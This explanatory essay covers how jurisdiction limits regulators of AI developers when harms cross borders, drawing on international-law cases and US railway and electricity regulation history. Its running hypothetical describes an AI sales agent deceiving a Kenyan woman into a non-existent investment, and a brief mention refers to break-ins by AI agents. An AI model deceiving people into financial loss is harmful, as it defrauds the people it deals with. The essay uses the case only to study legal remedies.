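# Jurisdictional limits of regulators overseeing AI developers when harms cross borders

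## What gives a regulator power over a company or a harm?

A regulator is a public body that a legislature sets up to supervise an industry or enforce a set of rules, such as a data protection authority, a utility commission or a consumer protection agency. It needs legal power, called jurisdiction, before it can act, and that power usually stops at a border. This limit causes problems with artificial intelligence (AI) because companies build a system in one place and offer it in many others. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-backed expert assessment, the harm may occur in a country other than the one where a company built or trained the system. Most of the law that governs such cases is older than computers. European regulators ran into the limit when they tried to collect fines from Clearview AI, a US facial recognition company, and the break-ins by AI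 agents in 2026 raised the problem again.

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California trains an AI model and runs it on servers in Ireland. A company in Ohio pays for access and uses the model as an automated sales agent. The agent phones a woman in Kenya and persuades her to put her savings into an investment that does not exist. California has the home regulator, which is the regulator where the developer is based. A host regulator is one where the system is used or the harm is felt, so Ohio and Kenya each have one, while Ireland only houses the servers.

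These regulators have only the powers that statutes give them, and the statutes limit those powers by subject matter, territory and party. A data protection authority in Kenya could ask how the agent got the woman's telephone number, but it may have no authority over fraudulent investments. An Ohio law on sales calls might cover only calls that people in Ohio receive. A statute about telephone companies does not cover a software developer, and even a statute about software developers is of little use against one that the regulator cannot bring before it. A regulator can pursue a case only if it falls within all three limits.

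### Making rules, hearing cases, compelling obedience

Lawyers divide jurisdiction into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to a person, company or event. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power of a court or tribunal to hear a case against a particular party. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to compel obedience, for example by seizing assets, searching premises or blocking a service. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) takes the same division from the Restatement (Fourth), an influential summary of US foreign relations law. The Restatement includes administrative tribunals as well as courts among the bodies that adjudicate, so the division also fits regulators, many of which write rules, hear complaints and impose fines themselves.

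According to a 2006 United Nations secretariat paper on extraterritorial jurisdiction (a state's power over people or conduct outside its territory), a country must have valid power to prescribe a law before it can adjudicate or enforce under it. But some national courts have held that a country may legislate and adjudicate even where it has no means of enforcing the result, and the paper cites a German ruling on Holocaust denial published on the internet. Kenya could therefore pass a law on automated sales agents that covers the California developer, and a Kenyan court could find that developer liable in its absence, but neither step would get the victim's money back.

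Enforcement is so much narrower because it requires officials to act where the company, the money or the evidence is. A statute passed in Nairobi interferes very little with life in California, but a Kenyan inspector who walked into the developer's office and copied its files would interfere a great deal. Under international law, the inspector would need the consent of the United States, whether to investigate or to make an arrest. The same limit applies to searches over computer networks, although it is harder to see there. The United Nations paper records that US investigators once searched data located in Russia on the ground that it would otherwise have been lost, and that lawyers usually regard such searches as a violation of sovereignty. A Kenyan official who broke into the Irish servers from Nairobi would arguably violate Ireland's sovereignty just as much as one who flew to Dublin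 to do it.

### The Lotus case

The classic authority for this asymmetry is the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus cut the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt in two on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

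France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law permitted it, while Turkey argued that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In September 1927 the judges split evenly, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. The court held that a country may not exercise its power in any form on another country's territory unless a rule permits it, but has wide freedom within its own territory to apply its law to events elsewhere. Turkey had arrested Demons in a Turkish port. The judges said it would undoubtedly have been unlawful for a warship at the scene to send an officer aboard the foreign vessel, even just to take evidence.

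The judges also treated a ship as the territory of the state whose flag it flies. The negligent act began on the Lotus and took effect on the Boz-Kourt. Both parts were needed to make an offence, so both countries could prosecute the whole of it. Lawyers call this concurrent jurisdiction. In the invented case, Kenya and California could likewise both have jurisdiction over the sales agent.

Loder, in *Dissenting Opinion by M. Loder*, attacked the premise that everything international law does not prohibit is permitted. In his view, a country's criminal law could not reach a foreigner's act abroad just because the foreigner later entered its territory. Governments later reversed the majority's narrow result through the 1958 Convention on the High Seas, which allows only the flag state or the officer's own state to prosecute over a collision. The majority's broader reasoning survived, and the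 United Nations paper still starts from it. But practice has also moved some way towards Loder's view, because lawyers now expect a country to name the connection it relies on. Ryngaert quotes the Restatement (Fourth) as requiring a "genuine connection" between the country and what it seeks to regulate.

### Which connections count

Regulators base most claims of jurisdiction on four connections to a company or harm, all listed in the American Law Institute's 1987 *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, the predecessor of the *Restatement (Fourth)*.

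Territory is the oldest connection. A country may regulate conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part within its borders, so the United States can regulate the training in California and the sales operation in Ohio. Nationality allows a country to regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, so the developer would not escape US law by moving its engineers to Dublin. A country may also regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, which is Kenya's strongest basis for jurisdiction. The last connection is protection of the state, which covers foreign threats to national security or similar interests. It would matter if the agent had attacked a government network, but a private fraud does not qualify.

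Some countries also claim jurisdiction when the victim is one of their nationals. The United Nations paper describes this ground as once contested but now more widely accepted, particularly for terrorism. Kenya does not need it here because the woman lost her money in Kenya. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) also mentions market access, where a country makes following its rules a condition of selling there.

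Even territory can be an unclear basis for jurisdiction. Ryngaert regrets that the drafters did not say how strong a territorial link has to be, and asks whether the US has jurisdiction over a payment between foreigners because the dollars cleared through a US bank account. The Irish servers raise a similar question. Ireland plainly has power over a data centre on its soil, but it is far less clear whether running the computation near Dublin gives Ireland a genuine connection to a fraud that an Ohio company committed against a Kenyan.

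### Alcoa and the effects doctrine

Under the effects doctrine, a state may regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects inside its territory. American courts did not always accept this doctrine. According to *United States v. Nippon Paper*, Justice Holmes began in an earlier antitrust case from the rule that only the law of the place where someone acts decides whether the act is lawful. The Second Circuit broke with that rule in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), usually known as *Alcoa*.

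French, German, Swiss, British and Canadian aluminium producers set up a Swiss company, the Alliance, to limit their output. Under a 1936 agreement, each member paid a royalty on production above its quota, and the members decided that shipments to the United States would count towards the quotas. The US government sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law. The court said it was settled law that a country may hold foreigners liable for conduct abroad if it has consequences at home that the country condemns. But it read the Sherman Act more narrowly, holding that the agreement was unlawful if its members intended to affect imports into the United States and did affect them. The judges reasoned that without the intent requirement, almost any cut in supply in Europe or South America could become an American offence.

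Intent was easy to show because the members had changed the agreement for that purpose, but effect was harder to prove. Average annual imports had risen from about 15 million pounds to about 33 million, while falling from 15.6 to 12.6 per cent of domestic production, and the judges declined to infer anything from either figure. Instead, they held that once the government had proved intent, the burden was on the Canadian member to show that the agreement had not affected imports, which it failed to do.

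In the invented case, the two conditions separate the customer from the developer. The Ohio company set its agent to call Kenyan numbers, so it meant to affect people in Kenya. The developer may never have thought about Kenya. That would help the developer if Kenya had copied the Alcoa test, but the test was a reading of one American statute and does not bind anyone else. A substantial effect is enough under section 409 of the Restatement (Fourth), which is reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, a page of an online casebook.

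### The presumption against extraterritoriality

A country may have the power to regulate conduct abroad without having used it. Under the presumption against extraterritoriality, US courts take a federal statute to apply only inside the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. This test of what Congress meant is separate from the effects doctrine, which concerns what international law allows, and a regulator has to satisfy both.

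The U.S. Supreme Court applied the presumption in 2023 in Abitron v. Hetronic. Hetronic, an American maker of remote controls for construction equipment, had won about $96 million from a group of foreign companies and an individual who put its trademarks on their own products and sold them mostly in Europe. The appeals court upheld the award because the foreign sales had a sufficient impact within the United States, which is close to the reasoning in Alcoa. The Supreme Court vacated the judgment. Under its test, judges first ask whether Congress clearly and affirmatively instructed that the provision cover foreign conduct. If not, they identify the provision's focus and ask whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States. For trademarks, the relevant conduct was use of the mark in commerce, so sales abroad fell outside the statute. Four of the nine justices would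 instead have asked where consumers were likely to be confused, which could have brought some foreign sales within the statute.

The choice between those tests matters to any agency whose statute is general and doesn't mention foreign conduct. Transnational Litigation Blog's *The New (Old) Presumption Against Extraterritoriality* notes that the reach of US law changes whenever the presumption does, and that the presumption has changed a lot recently. The geographic reach of an agency's authority can therefore shrink even if Congress hasn't amended the statute.

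State legislatures set the scope of their own laws. According to the *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, not where the company is registered. For example, SB 1001, which regulates automated accounts that pose as people, covers communications with "persons in California". This lets California regulate foreign companies, but it doesn't help the woman in Kenya. The home regulator could have authority over the developer but no rule to apply on her behalf.

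She would also find it hard to bypass the regulators and sue. Foreigners used to sue over grave abuses abroad under the Alien Tort Statute, an eighteenth-century law, but the presumption restricted such suits between 2013 and 2021, as Debevoise's *Supreme Court Narrows Liability Under the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) describes. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), brought by people who alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped China identify and apprehend them. The justices held that courts may not create new rights to sue for violations of international norms, which ends human rights claims under the statute, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (2026) explains. An ordinary fraud would probably not have qualified even before the ruling. Claimants can still turn to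 state tort law and foreign law, and Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* (2026) expects them to try both.

### Who could do what in the invented case

The table assumes that each place has a regulator or court with power over the subject, which is generous.

| Place | Make rules | Hear a case | Obtain evidence | Collect a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (developer) | Yes, by territory | Yes, if the statute covers victims abroad | From the developer | From the developer |
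| Ireland (servers) | Yes, for the data centre | Doubtful for the fraud itself | From the servers | Only from assets in Ireland |
| Ohio (customer) | Yes, for the customer's use | Against the customer; the developer may object | From the customer | From the customer |
| Kenya (victim) | Yes, by effects | Yes, if Kenyan law allows a case against an absent company | From the victim and local records | Only from assets in Kenya |

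All four can make rules of some kind. They differ more in the last two columns, because each place can reach only what is located there. Kenya has the strongest reason to act, but it has nothing to seize unless one of the companies keeps money there. California has the most power over the developer. But nobody in California lost anything, so it has the least reason to act, and the law of jurisdiction permits a home regulator to act without requiring it to. In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) argues that liability regimes that stop at the border are increasingly inadequate for harms of this type, and looks to nuclear accidents and vaccine injuries for models of pooled compensation. In this case, though, a willing regulator in California or Ohio could do much of what Kenya cannot.

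### Dismissal and referral

Suppose the woman complains to the agency that oversees telephone companies in Ohio, because the fraud reached her by telephone. The agency has no power over AI sales agents, so it closes the case without ruling on whether her complaint is right. This is called a jurisdictional dismissal. She may normally file a new complaint with a body that does have the power, if the time limit has not run out. In a decision on the merits, by contrast, the body weighs the evidence and finds that the agent did or did not deceive her, and the losing side usually cannot bring the same claim again.

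A defendant can raise this defence even after a court has ruled against it. In July 2026 CACI (2026), a US military contractor, asked a federal appeals court to vacate a judgment against it over the torture and mistreatment of detainees in Iraq and order the case dismissed. It argued that the Cisco ruling showed the trial court never had jurisdiction. A dismissal on that ground would cancel the judgment without any finding that the detainees' account was false.

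A referral means passing a complaint or finding to another body that has the power to act on it. After dismissing the complaint, the Ohio agency might refer it to the state's attorney general or leave the woman to work out where to go next. A referral saves her that search but gives the recipient no new powers. A California agency whose statute protects only people in California would have to dismiss the complaint too.

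## What did state railway commissions do about traffic that crossed state lines?

American state regulators received complaints outside their powers long before AI agents existed. In the 1870s, legislatures in Illinois, Iowa, Wisconsin and Minnesota passed laws on what railways could charge, and many states set up commissions to supervise the companies. But a farmer's corn might cross half a dozen states to reach market, and each commission's authority ended at the state line.

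### Wisconsin's rates and the silence of Congress

Wisconsin's law of 1874 set maximum fares and freight rates for every railway in the state. It exempted freight that only passed through the state but covered journeys that started or ended there, including those to and from other states. Out-of-state bondholders of the Chicago & Northwestern Railway sued to stop the company from obeying the law, and stockholders brought a similar suit. They complained that Wisconsin classified freight differently from Illinois, Iowa and Minnesota, making it practically impossible to carry goods from Wisconsin into those states.

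The investors lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Peik v. Chicago and North-Western Railway Company* (1877). Chief Justice Waite wrote that until Congress legislated, Wisconsin could provide for people inside the state even if doing so indirectly affected people outside. His reasoning was close to the effects doctrine, since he described the law as reaching only local commerce and interstate commerce that "directly affects the people of Wisconsin". The Court gave this point a single paragraph. Most of its attention in that group of cases went to the railways' main argument, that no legislature could cap their charges at all.

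### Peoria, Gilman and New York

Illinois took a similar view of its own powers. Its statute, passed in 1871 and revised in 1873, required a railway to charge less for a shorter haul than for a longer one in the same direction on the same line. A railway that broke the rule faced a penalty of up to $5,000, and the customer could recover three times the damage. The state sued the Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway over two carloads bound for New York City.

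| | From Peoria | From Gilman |
|---|---|---|
| Miles inside Illinois | 109 | 23 |
| Rate per 100 pounds | 15 cents | 25 cents |
| Charge for a carload of 26,000 pounds | $39 | $65 |

The Gilman shippers paid two-thirds more for a journey that was 86 miles shorter. *Houston East & West Texas Railway Co. v. United States* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) explains that railways often priced this way because they faced more competition on long routes.

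Most of the track lay outside Illinois, and the Illinois Supreme Court said it had no power over carriage in other states. It presumed that the railway had spread each price evenly over every mile, which allowed the judges to isolate the Illinois part. If the line ran 900 miles beyond the state border, for example, the Gilman carload would have cost about 7 cents a mile and the Peoria carload about 3.9 cents. For the 23 miles of Illinois track that both carloads used, the railway would then have collected about $1.62 from the Gilman customer and 89 cents from the Peoria customer. The court treated that difference as discrimination inside Illinois.

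The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886). Justice Miller, writing for the majority, treated each trip as a single journey with a single price. Illinois could regulate a shipment from Cairo to Chicago, both in the state, but it could not separately regulate the Illinois portion of a through rate. Miller gave the example of a railway willing to carry corn from Peoria to New York for 15 cents. Under the Illinois rule, it would have to charge 25 cents because it had already charged someone in Gilman that much. He thought the damage to trade would be enormous if every state along the line imposed its own rates and methods. Only Congress could regulate interstate traffic, and a state law on it was void even for the miles inside the state.

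Miller had been in the majority in Peik and accepted his share of responsibility for its language, but he said the justices had not fully considered in those cases whether a state could divide up a through rate. Waite, who had written the Peik opinion, now dissented along with Justices Bradley and Gray. They pointed out that Congress could have regulated these rates but never had. Illinois had created the railway, and the company's right to charge anything came from state law, so the dissenters saw no reason for the state to lose control just because the cargo was leaving the state.

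Miller was right that Illinois could not change the price of its 23 miles without changing the price of the whole trip. But the dissenters also had a point, because after the ruling no regulator in the country could act on a complaint like that of the Gilman shippers. The ruling rested on what lawyers call the dormant commerce clause, the constitutional doctrine that limits state laws burdening or reaching into interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. The doctrine later created a similar gap in electricity regulation, in the Attleboro decision.

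### The Interstate Commerce Commission

Congress responded a little over three months later with the Interstate Commerce Act of 4 February 1887. The Act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), a federal regulator with authority over unreasonable rates and unjust discrimination on interstate railways. Section 3 forbade railways from unduly favouring one place over another. Section 1 excluded transport wholly within one state, leaving it to the state commissions.

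The new law was weak at first. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Railroad Commission of Wisconsin v. Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad Company* (1922), the railways used the law's cumbersome procedures to defeat its purpose. Congress amended it several times, but the ICC did not get summary and effectively complete authority over the companies until 1910. Still, a state commission that could not decide a complaint about an interstate rate could now send it to the ICC.

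### May refer or must refer

Several states passed laws on what their commissions should do with such complaints. Ohio's law, *Investigation into violations of the interstate commerce law* in the Ohio Revised Code, allows the state's public utilities commission to investigate interstate freight rates on its own initiative and requires it to investigate when it receives a complaint, such as one from a Toledo mill about the rate on its flour to Buffalo. If the commission thinks the rate is excessive, discriminatory or contrary to federal law or ICC orders, it must present the facts to the railway and ask for the changes it advises. The railway can refuse, because the commission has no power to set the rate. If the railway does not make the changes within a reasonable time, the commission must petition the ICC for relief.

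Oklahoma put much the same sequence into its constitution, in *Section IX-32* (Justia). The commission must investigate passenger fares as well as freight rates, and can do so without a complaint. If the railway ignores its request, the commission must notify the ICC and apply for relief, represented by the attorney general or another lawyer designated by law.

Other states gave their commissions more discretion. Idaho's 1913 law, in PocketLaw's *Interstate Rates*, covers the transmission of messages and conversations as well as railways. Under it, the commission can investigate and may apply to the ICC or to any competent court. A 1911 Kansas law, now the Kansas Legislature's *Same; application for relief from interstate rates or regulations*, also uses "may". So does New York's law, in PocketLaw's *Duties of Commissioner as to Interstate Traffic*, which allows the state's commissioner to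 forward the facts without a formal petition.

The Minnesota Statutes' chapter *Railroad and Warehouse Commission*, as it stood in 1949, required the commission to dismiss a rate case if it decided that it had no jurisdiction because the traffic was interstate, and to give that reason. The complainant could appeal to a district court. If even one commissioner disagreed with the dismissal, the question of jurisdiction went to the court without an appeal. If the court ruled that the commission had jurisdiction, the case went back for a decision on the merits.

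A Minnesota resident could also write a petition to the ICC and file it with the state commission. If the commission thought the matter was of public interest, it had to forward the petition, take the resident's place in the case and pursue it at the state's expense. This was valuable to small shippers who had a good case but could not afford to fight a railway in Washington. If the resident had already started a case at the ICC, the commission could choose whether to take it over.

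| State | Investigate the rate | Ask the railway to change it | Go to the federal regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | May; must after a complaint | Must, if it finds fault | Must, if the railway does not comply |
| Oklahoma | Must | Must, if it finds fault | Must, if the railway does not comply |
| Idaho | May | No such step | May, or may go to court |
| Kansas | No duty in this section | No such step | May |
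| New York | May | No such step | May, or may just supply the facts |
| Minnesota | No duty in this section | No such step | Must file a resident's petition if it is of public interest |

The difference between "may" and "shall" matters less than it appears to in the table. Ohio's commission had to petition only if it first concluded that the rate was wrong, and Minnesota's could decline a petition by deciding that the public had no interest in it. The Toledo mill was therefore entitled to an investigation but not to a petition. In Idaho or New York it would not have been entitled even to an investigation, because the commission could lawfully do nothing. In all of these states, the ICC still decided the rate itself.

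These laws also depended on the ICC continuing to exist. Congress abolished it at the end of 1995, but the Ohio and Idaho laws still name it. Ohio's commission therefore has a duty to petition a body that no longer exists, and its statute names no successor. Kansas amended its section in 2000, and it now refers to "the relevant federal agency", which will remain accurate if Congress reorganises railway regulation again. New York substituted the US Department of Transportation, but a later phrase in the same sentence still refers to the rulings of "that commission".

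### Louisiana's petition against Texas rates

In March 1911, Louisiana's railroad commission petitioned the ICC on behalf of Shreveport, a town near the Texas border whose merchants competed with those of Dallas for customers in east Texas. The Texas commission had set low rates for journeys inside Texas, which put Shreveport's merchants at a disadvantage, according to *The Shreveport Case*, a 1916 note in the St. Louis Law Review. Sending farm wagons 42 miles from Shreveport to Marshall, Texas, cost 56 cents per 100 pounds, while sending them 147 miles from Dallas to Marshall cost 36.8 cents. Per mile, the Shreveport merchants paid more than five times as much.

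Louisiana could not regulate either rate. One was interstate, so Wabash put it beyond any state's control, and the other was under Texas's authority. The note mentions no statute that required Louisiana to go to the ICC, so its commission may have chosen to.

The railways conceded that the rates put Shreveport at an undue disadvantage, but argued that they charged the low Texas rates only because a state commission had ordered them to. ICC Commissioner Lane noted that the companies had never challenged Texas in court or asked the ICC for help, and concluded that they had adopted the Texas policy as their own. The ICC ordered them to stop discriminating, and the Commerce Court, a specialised federal court, upheld the order.

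In June 1914 the railways lost again, by seven votes to two, in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Houston East and West Texas Railway Company v. United States*, usually known as the Shreveport case. Section 1 of the Interstate Commerce Act still excluded traffic within a single state, but the justices held that Congress could control local rates that injured interstate commerce, and that it had given the ICC this power by banning undue preference. The railways could comply by raising their Texas rates and keeping any interstate rates the ICC had found reasonable. Texas rules that conflicted with a lawful ICC order could not bind them.

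Louisiana's petition was important because the courts would not have disturbed the Texas rates on their own. In the Minnesota Rate Cases of 1913, the U.S. Supreme Court had refused to strike down state rates merely because they affected interstate ones. The Court later explained that Congress had not meant anyone to interfere with such rates until the ICC had investigated and found unjust discrimination. Louisiana had no power over the Texas rates, but its complaint led the ICC to make that finding in the Shreveport proceedings and act on it.

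It took more than three years, and the outcome did not end the dispute. The 1916 note reports that Texas voluntarily withdrew its local rate, which allowed the railways to charge uniform rates. It argues that the ICC treated the railways unfairly by leaving them between two governments with opposing orders, and that Texas should have been a party to the case. The 1922 Wisconsin opinion lists several later proceedings that grew out of the dispute, including an ICC case in the name of Louisiana's commission.

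### Wisconsin's two-cent fare

The Shreveport case concerned rates that harmed one town, but after the First World War the ICC claimed power over every passenger fare in a state. The federal government had run the railways from January 1918 until March 1920, while labour and material costs rose sharply, and the owners did not want them back without financial help. The Transportation Act of 1920 therefore required the ICC to set rates that would give the railways, as a whole or in regional groups, a fair return on their property. The Act set this return at 5.5 per cent for the first two years and let the ICC add half a per cent for improvements.

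The Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) raised interstate freight rates by 35 per cent and passenger fares by 20 per cent for a group of railways that included Wisconsin's. The companies then asked Wisconsin's commission for the same increases on traffic within the state. The state commission granted the freight increase but refused the passenger one because a state statute capped fares at two cents a mile, below the 3.6 cents the ICC considered necessary.

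Two passengers sitting side by side could therefore pay different fares for the same service, and people had begun to save money by splitting their tickets at the state line. On a trip with 100 miles in Wisconsin and 50 in Minnesota, a through ticket at 3.6 cents a mile would cost $5.40. A local ticket to the border at two cents a mile, plus a second ticket at the interstate rate for the rest of the trip, would cost $3.80. The ICC estimated that the two-cent fare would cost Wisconsin's railways $6 million a year. In November 1920 it ordered them to raise all their local fares in line with the interstate ones.

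Chief Justice Taft rejected one of the ICC's two grounds for this order, that low local fares harmed interstate passengers. Low fares to and from border towns did harm them, but the order also covered trips between towns deep inside Wisconsin, where low fares might not. He accepted the other ground, which concerned railway revenue. Half of the railways' passenger receipts nationwide came from journeys within a single state, so if those fares stayed low, interstate fares might have to rise further to produce the return Congress wanted. The 1920 Act allowed the ICC to remove unjust discrimination against interstate commerce, and Taft read this to include a general gap between local and interstate fares. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld an injunction that stopped Wisconsin officials from interfering with the higher fares.

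The connection between local and interstate traffic counted against the states in both Wabash and the Wisconsin case. Illinois could not regulate the 23 miles of a journey within its borders because they were part of a longer interstate trip. In the Wisconsin case, the ICC was allowed to regulate journeys that never left the state, since they affected the finances of the national system. Taft limited this power, saying the ICC should act only against substantial disparities and leave the states to adjust local rates relative to one another, around the general level it had found fair. But federal control of local rates continued, and the U.S. Supreme Court (1931) upheld another ICC order that raised state-set freight rates to match interstate ones.

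### The states' complaint about cooperation

The 1920 Act offered a way to avoid these fights. It required the ICC to notify a state before dealing with a rate the state had set. It also allowed the ICC to confer with state commissions, hold joint hearings with them and use their services and records. The state commissions had asked Congress for these provisions, hoping that joint hearings would settle most conflicts and that the ICC would rarely have to override a state.

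In October 1921 John Benton, general solicitor of the National Association of Railway and Utilities Commissioners, told senators that the Interstate Commerce Commission had never let a state commission sit with it in a case about state-set rates, or even discuss the rates in a joint conference (Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, *Modification of Transportation Act, 1920*, 1922).

Benton's main example was New York, where state law capped fares at three cents a mile unless a railway could show that this did not cover the cost of the service. The railways offered no evidence beyond pointing to the ICC's interstate increase, so the state commission refused them. In November 1920 the ICC ordered the increase itself, along with higher charges for sleeping cars and for carrying milk and cream. A dissenting ICC commissioner thought the railways could have gone back to New York to prove their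 case first. Benton also objected to how long such orders could last. They had previously expired after two years, but under the 1920 Act they could continue until the ICC withdrew them, so a state could lose control of its local fares indefinitely.

The states had already raised the matter with the ICC. On 22 January 1921, three ICC commissioners met the association's representatives in Washington. The states wanted to know which kinds of case the ICC considered suitable for cooperation and how to begin one. Edgar Clark, the ICC's chairman, thought it unwise to define the kinds of case in advance. The commissioners pointed out that the ICC had asked state commissions to hold hearings on building and abandoning railway lines, and that California's commission had agreed to hold one on shared terminals in Oakland. ICC examiners had also sat with the Illinois and Mississippi commissions in state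 rate proceedings.

Benton was an advocate for the states, but none of these examples contradicts him. The ICC let state commissions gather evidence for it and sent its own staff to state hearings. State commissioners had also sat with it in the national rate case of 1920, but that case dealt only with interstate rates. The ICC sat alone in the cases that mattered most to the states, where it might override their decisions.

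Senator Albert Cummins, who chaired the committee, agreed with Benton that the ICC had gone too far. He said Congress had meant it to examine particular rates, not to raise whole groups of rates. He also predicted the Supreme Court would never read the fair-return section as giving the ICC more power over state rates. Four months later, in the Wisconsin case, the justices agreed that the section gave no such power by itself, but they upheld the ICC's order by reading the section together with the ban on discrimination. Taft suggested that conferences with state commissions might make rigid federal orders unnecessary, but he could not require the ICC to hold them because Congress had written "may".

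Minnesota changed its law to make agreement with the ICC easier. Acts of 1923 and 1927 let its commission cooperate with the ICC and hold joint hearings with it inside or outside the state. The commission could also depart from the state's rule that freight rates should follow distance, if doing so was necessary to bring local rates into line with interstate ones or to remove discrimination that ICC orders had created.

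## Why could neither state set the price of power sold across a border?

In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court barred states from setting the price of power that one utility sold to another across a state line. No federal regulator had authority over those sales either, and this gap lasted more than eight years. The similar gap that Wabash left in railway regulation had lasted only a few months, until Congress created the ICC.

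### A twenty-year contract

In 1917 the Narragansett Electric Lighting Company, which generated power in Providence, Rhode Island, made a twenty-year contract with the Attleboro Steam & Electric Company, a Massachusetts utility. Narragansett would sell Attleboro all the electricity it needed for itself and its customers at a specified basic rate. Narragansett delivered the current at the state line, and connecting wires carried it to a meter at Attleboro's station. Rhode Island's Public Utilities Commission authorised this special rate, and Attleboro dismantled its own generating plant.

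Then the cost of generating electricity rose. The commission allowed Narragansett to charge Attleboro more in 1921, but a federal court blocked the increase because the commission had not made an essential finding. Narragansett tried again in 1924 with a new price schedule for electric lighting companies that bought at least a minimum quantity. Attleboro was the only customer that bought enough.

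After hearing both companies, the commission found that Narragansett was operating the Attleboro service at a loss while earning a fair return from its other customers. It concluded that the old rate was unreasonable and would keep Narragansett from doing its full duty to its other customers, and it put the new rate into effect. Attleboro appealed to the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which reversed the order. The U.S. Supreme Court affirmed that decision in *Public Utilities Commission of Rhode Island v. Attleboro Steam & Electric Company* (1927).

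### Gas for households and gas for resale

Rhode Island conceded that the sale was interstate commerce, even though the electricity changed hands at the border. That did not settle the case, because the U.S. Supreme Court had let a state regulate an interstate sale seven years earlier, in *Pennsylvania Gas Co. v. Public Service Commission* (1920). A Pennsylvania company piped natural gas about fifty miles to Jamestown, New York, and sold it directly to homes and factories. Customers asked New York's commission to reduce the price. The Court held that the gas was still in interstate commerce when it reached them, but that the service was essentially local, like that of a gasworks in the town. New York could therefore regulate the price until Congress did. Congress had expressly kept gas out of the Interstate Commerce Act, so the Interstate Commerce Commission could not have heard the complaint.

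The Kansas Natural Gas Company piped gas from wells in Oklahoma and Kansas, some of it into Missouri, and sold it to local distributors, which resold it to households. Missouri sued to stop the company from charging distributors an extra 5 cents per 1,000 cubic feet without the state commission's consent (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, *Missouri ex rel. Barrett v. Kansas Natural Gas Co*, 1922). In Kansas, the state's highest court ordered the company to go back to its earlier rates. Both states lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Missouri ex Rel. Barrett v. Kansas Natural Gas Company* (1924). The justices held that wholesale gas moved in an unbroken interstate chain and that the national interest called for uniform treatment, even if this was only the uniformity of "governmental non-action", with nobody regulating the price.

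| Case | Buyer | State that tried to control the price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania Gas (1920) | Homes and factories | New York, where the buyers were | Allowed until Congress acted |
| Kansas Natural Gas (1924) | Distributors, for resale | Missouri and Kansas, where the distributors were | Barred |
| Attleboro (1927) | A utility, mainly for resale | Rhode Island, where the seller was | Barred |

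### Why Massachusetts lost its power too

Rhode Island argued that it was protecting local customers, who would pay more or get worse service if Narragansett kept losing money on Attleboro. Justice Sanford, writing for the majority, replied that the order set the price of the interstate sale itself. That made it a "direct burden" on interstate commerce, which no state could impose whatever its purpose. He did not think it mattered that Rhode Island was the state sending the power, or that most of Narragansett's business was local. The test was whether the particular business being regulated was local or national.

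Massachusetts was not a party and had made no order, but Sanford's reasoning also applied to it. If Rhode Island could raise the rate to help Narragansett's customers, Massachusetts could lower it to help Attleboro's. If Rhode Island then ordered a price of 3 cents a unit and Massachusetts ordered 2 cents, Narragansett could not charge both. Sanford concluded that neither state could regulate the rate and that only Congress could provide for its regulation. Congress had not done so, which left Narragansett with the 1917 rate for the remaining ten years of the contract.

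### Brandeis's dissent

Justice Brandeis, the only dissenter, thought the problem was essentially local. Attleboro took less than 3 per cent of the electricity produced by Narragansett, which had over 70,000 customers in Rhode Island. The state had chartered the company, and he saw no reason why it could not stop the company from discriminating against the state's own citizens. Congress had passed no law on electricity or any related subject, but Brandeis did not take that to mean the company had to go unregulated.

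Brandeis also disputed that the burden was direct. Taxes and safety rules for a power station raise the cost of the electricity it exports, but the Court had allowed states to impose both kinds of cost on goods bound for other states. He thought the commission's order was more like those measures than like the regulation of railway rates in Wabash. He distinguished the Kansas case because the gas company's business there was almost wholly interstate.

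His figures are less persuasive from Attleboro's side of the border. The sale took less than 3 per cent of Narragansett's output, but it was Attleboro's entire supply, because Attleboro had dismantled its plant. A Massachusetts commission could have called the same sale essential to its own residents. A test based on percentages would also make a state's authority depend on how much the company exported. The comparison with taxes has a weakness too, since a tax on a power station raises costs for all its customers, whereas this order raised the price for a single buyer in another state. A commission that answers to Rhode Island has an incentive to favour local customers over that buyer, although in this case it had found that the new rate would bring Narragansett only a fair return.

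But Sanford's argument about Massachusetts would also have barred New York from regulating in the Pennsylvania case. The company there also supplied Warren, Corry and Erie, all in Pennsylvania. That state could have complained that a low price in Jamestown pushed costs onto its own residents, just as Rhode Island complained about Attleboro. The Court still let New York regulate unless Congress stepped in. It could have let Rhode Island do the same and dealt with a conflicting Massachusetts order if one ever came.

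Sanford was right that neither state could fairly judge a price that divided their residents. But Brandeis had the better answer to what should happen until Congress gave the decision to someone else, because the majority accepted a certain regulatory gap to avoid a conflict that might never have arisen. A regulatory gap is conduct that no regulator has both the power and the means to address. The Court has since moved away from the direct-burden test, and other dormant commerce clause tests now apply to state laws, including those on AI.

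### The laws of 1935 and 1938

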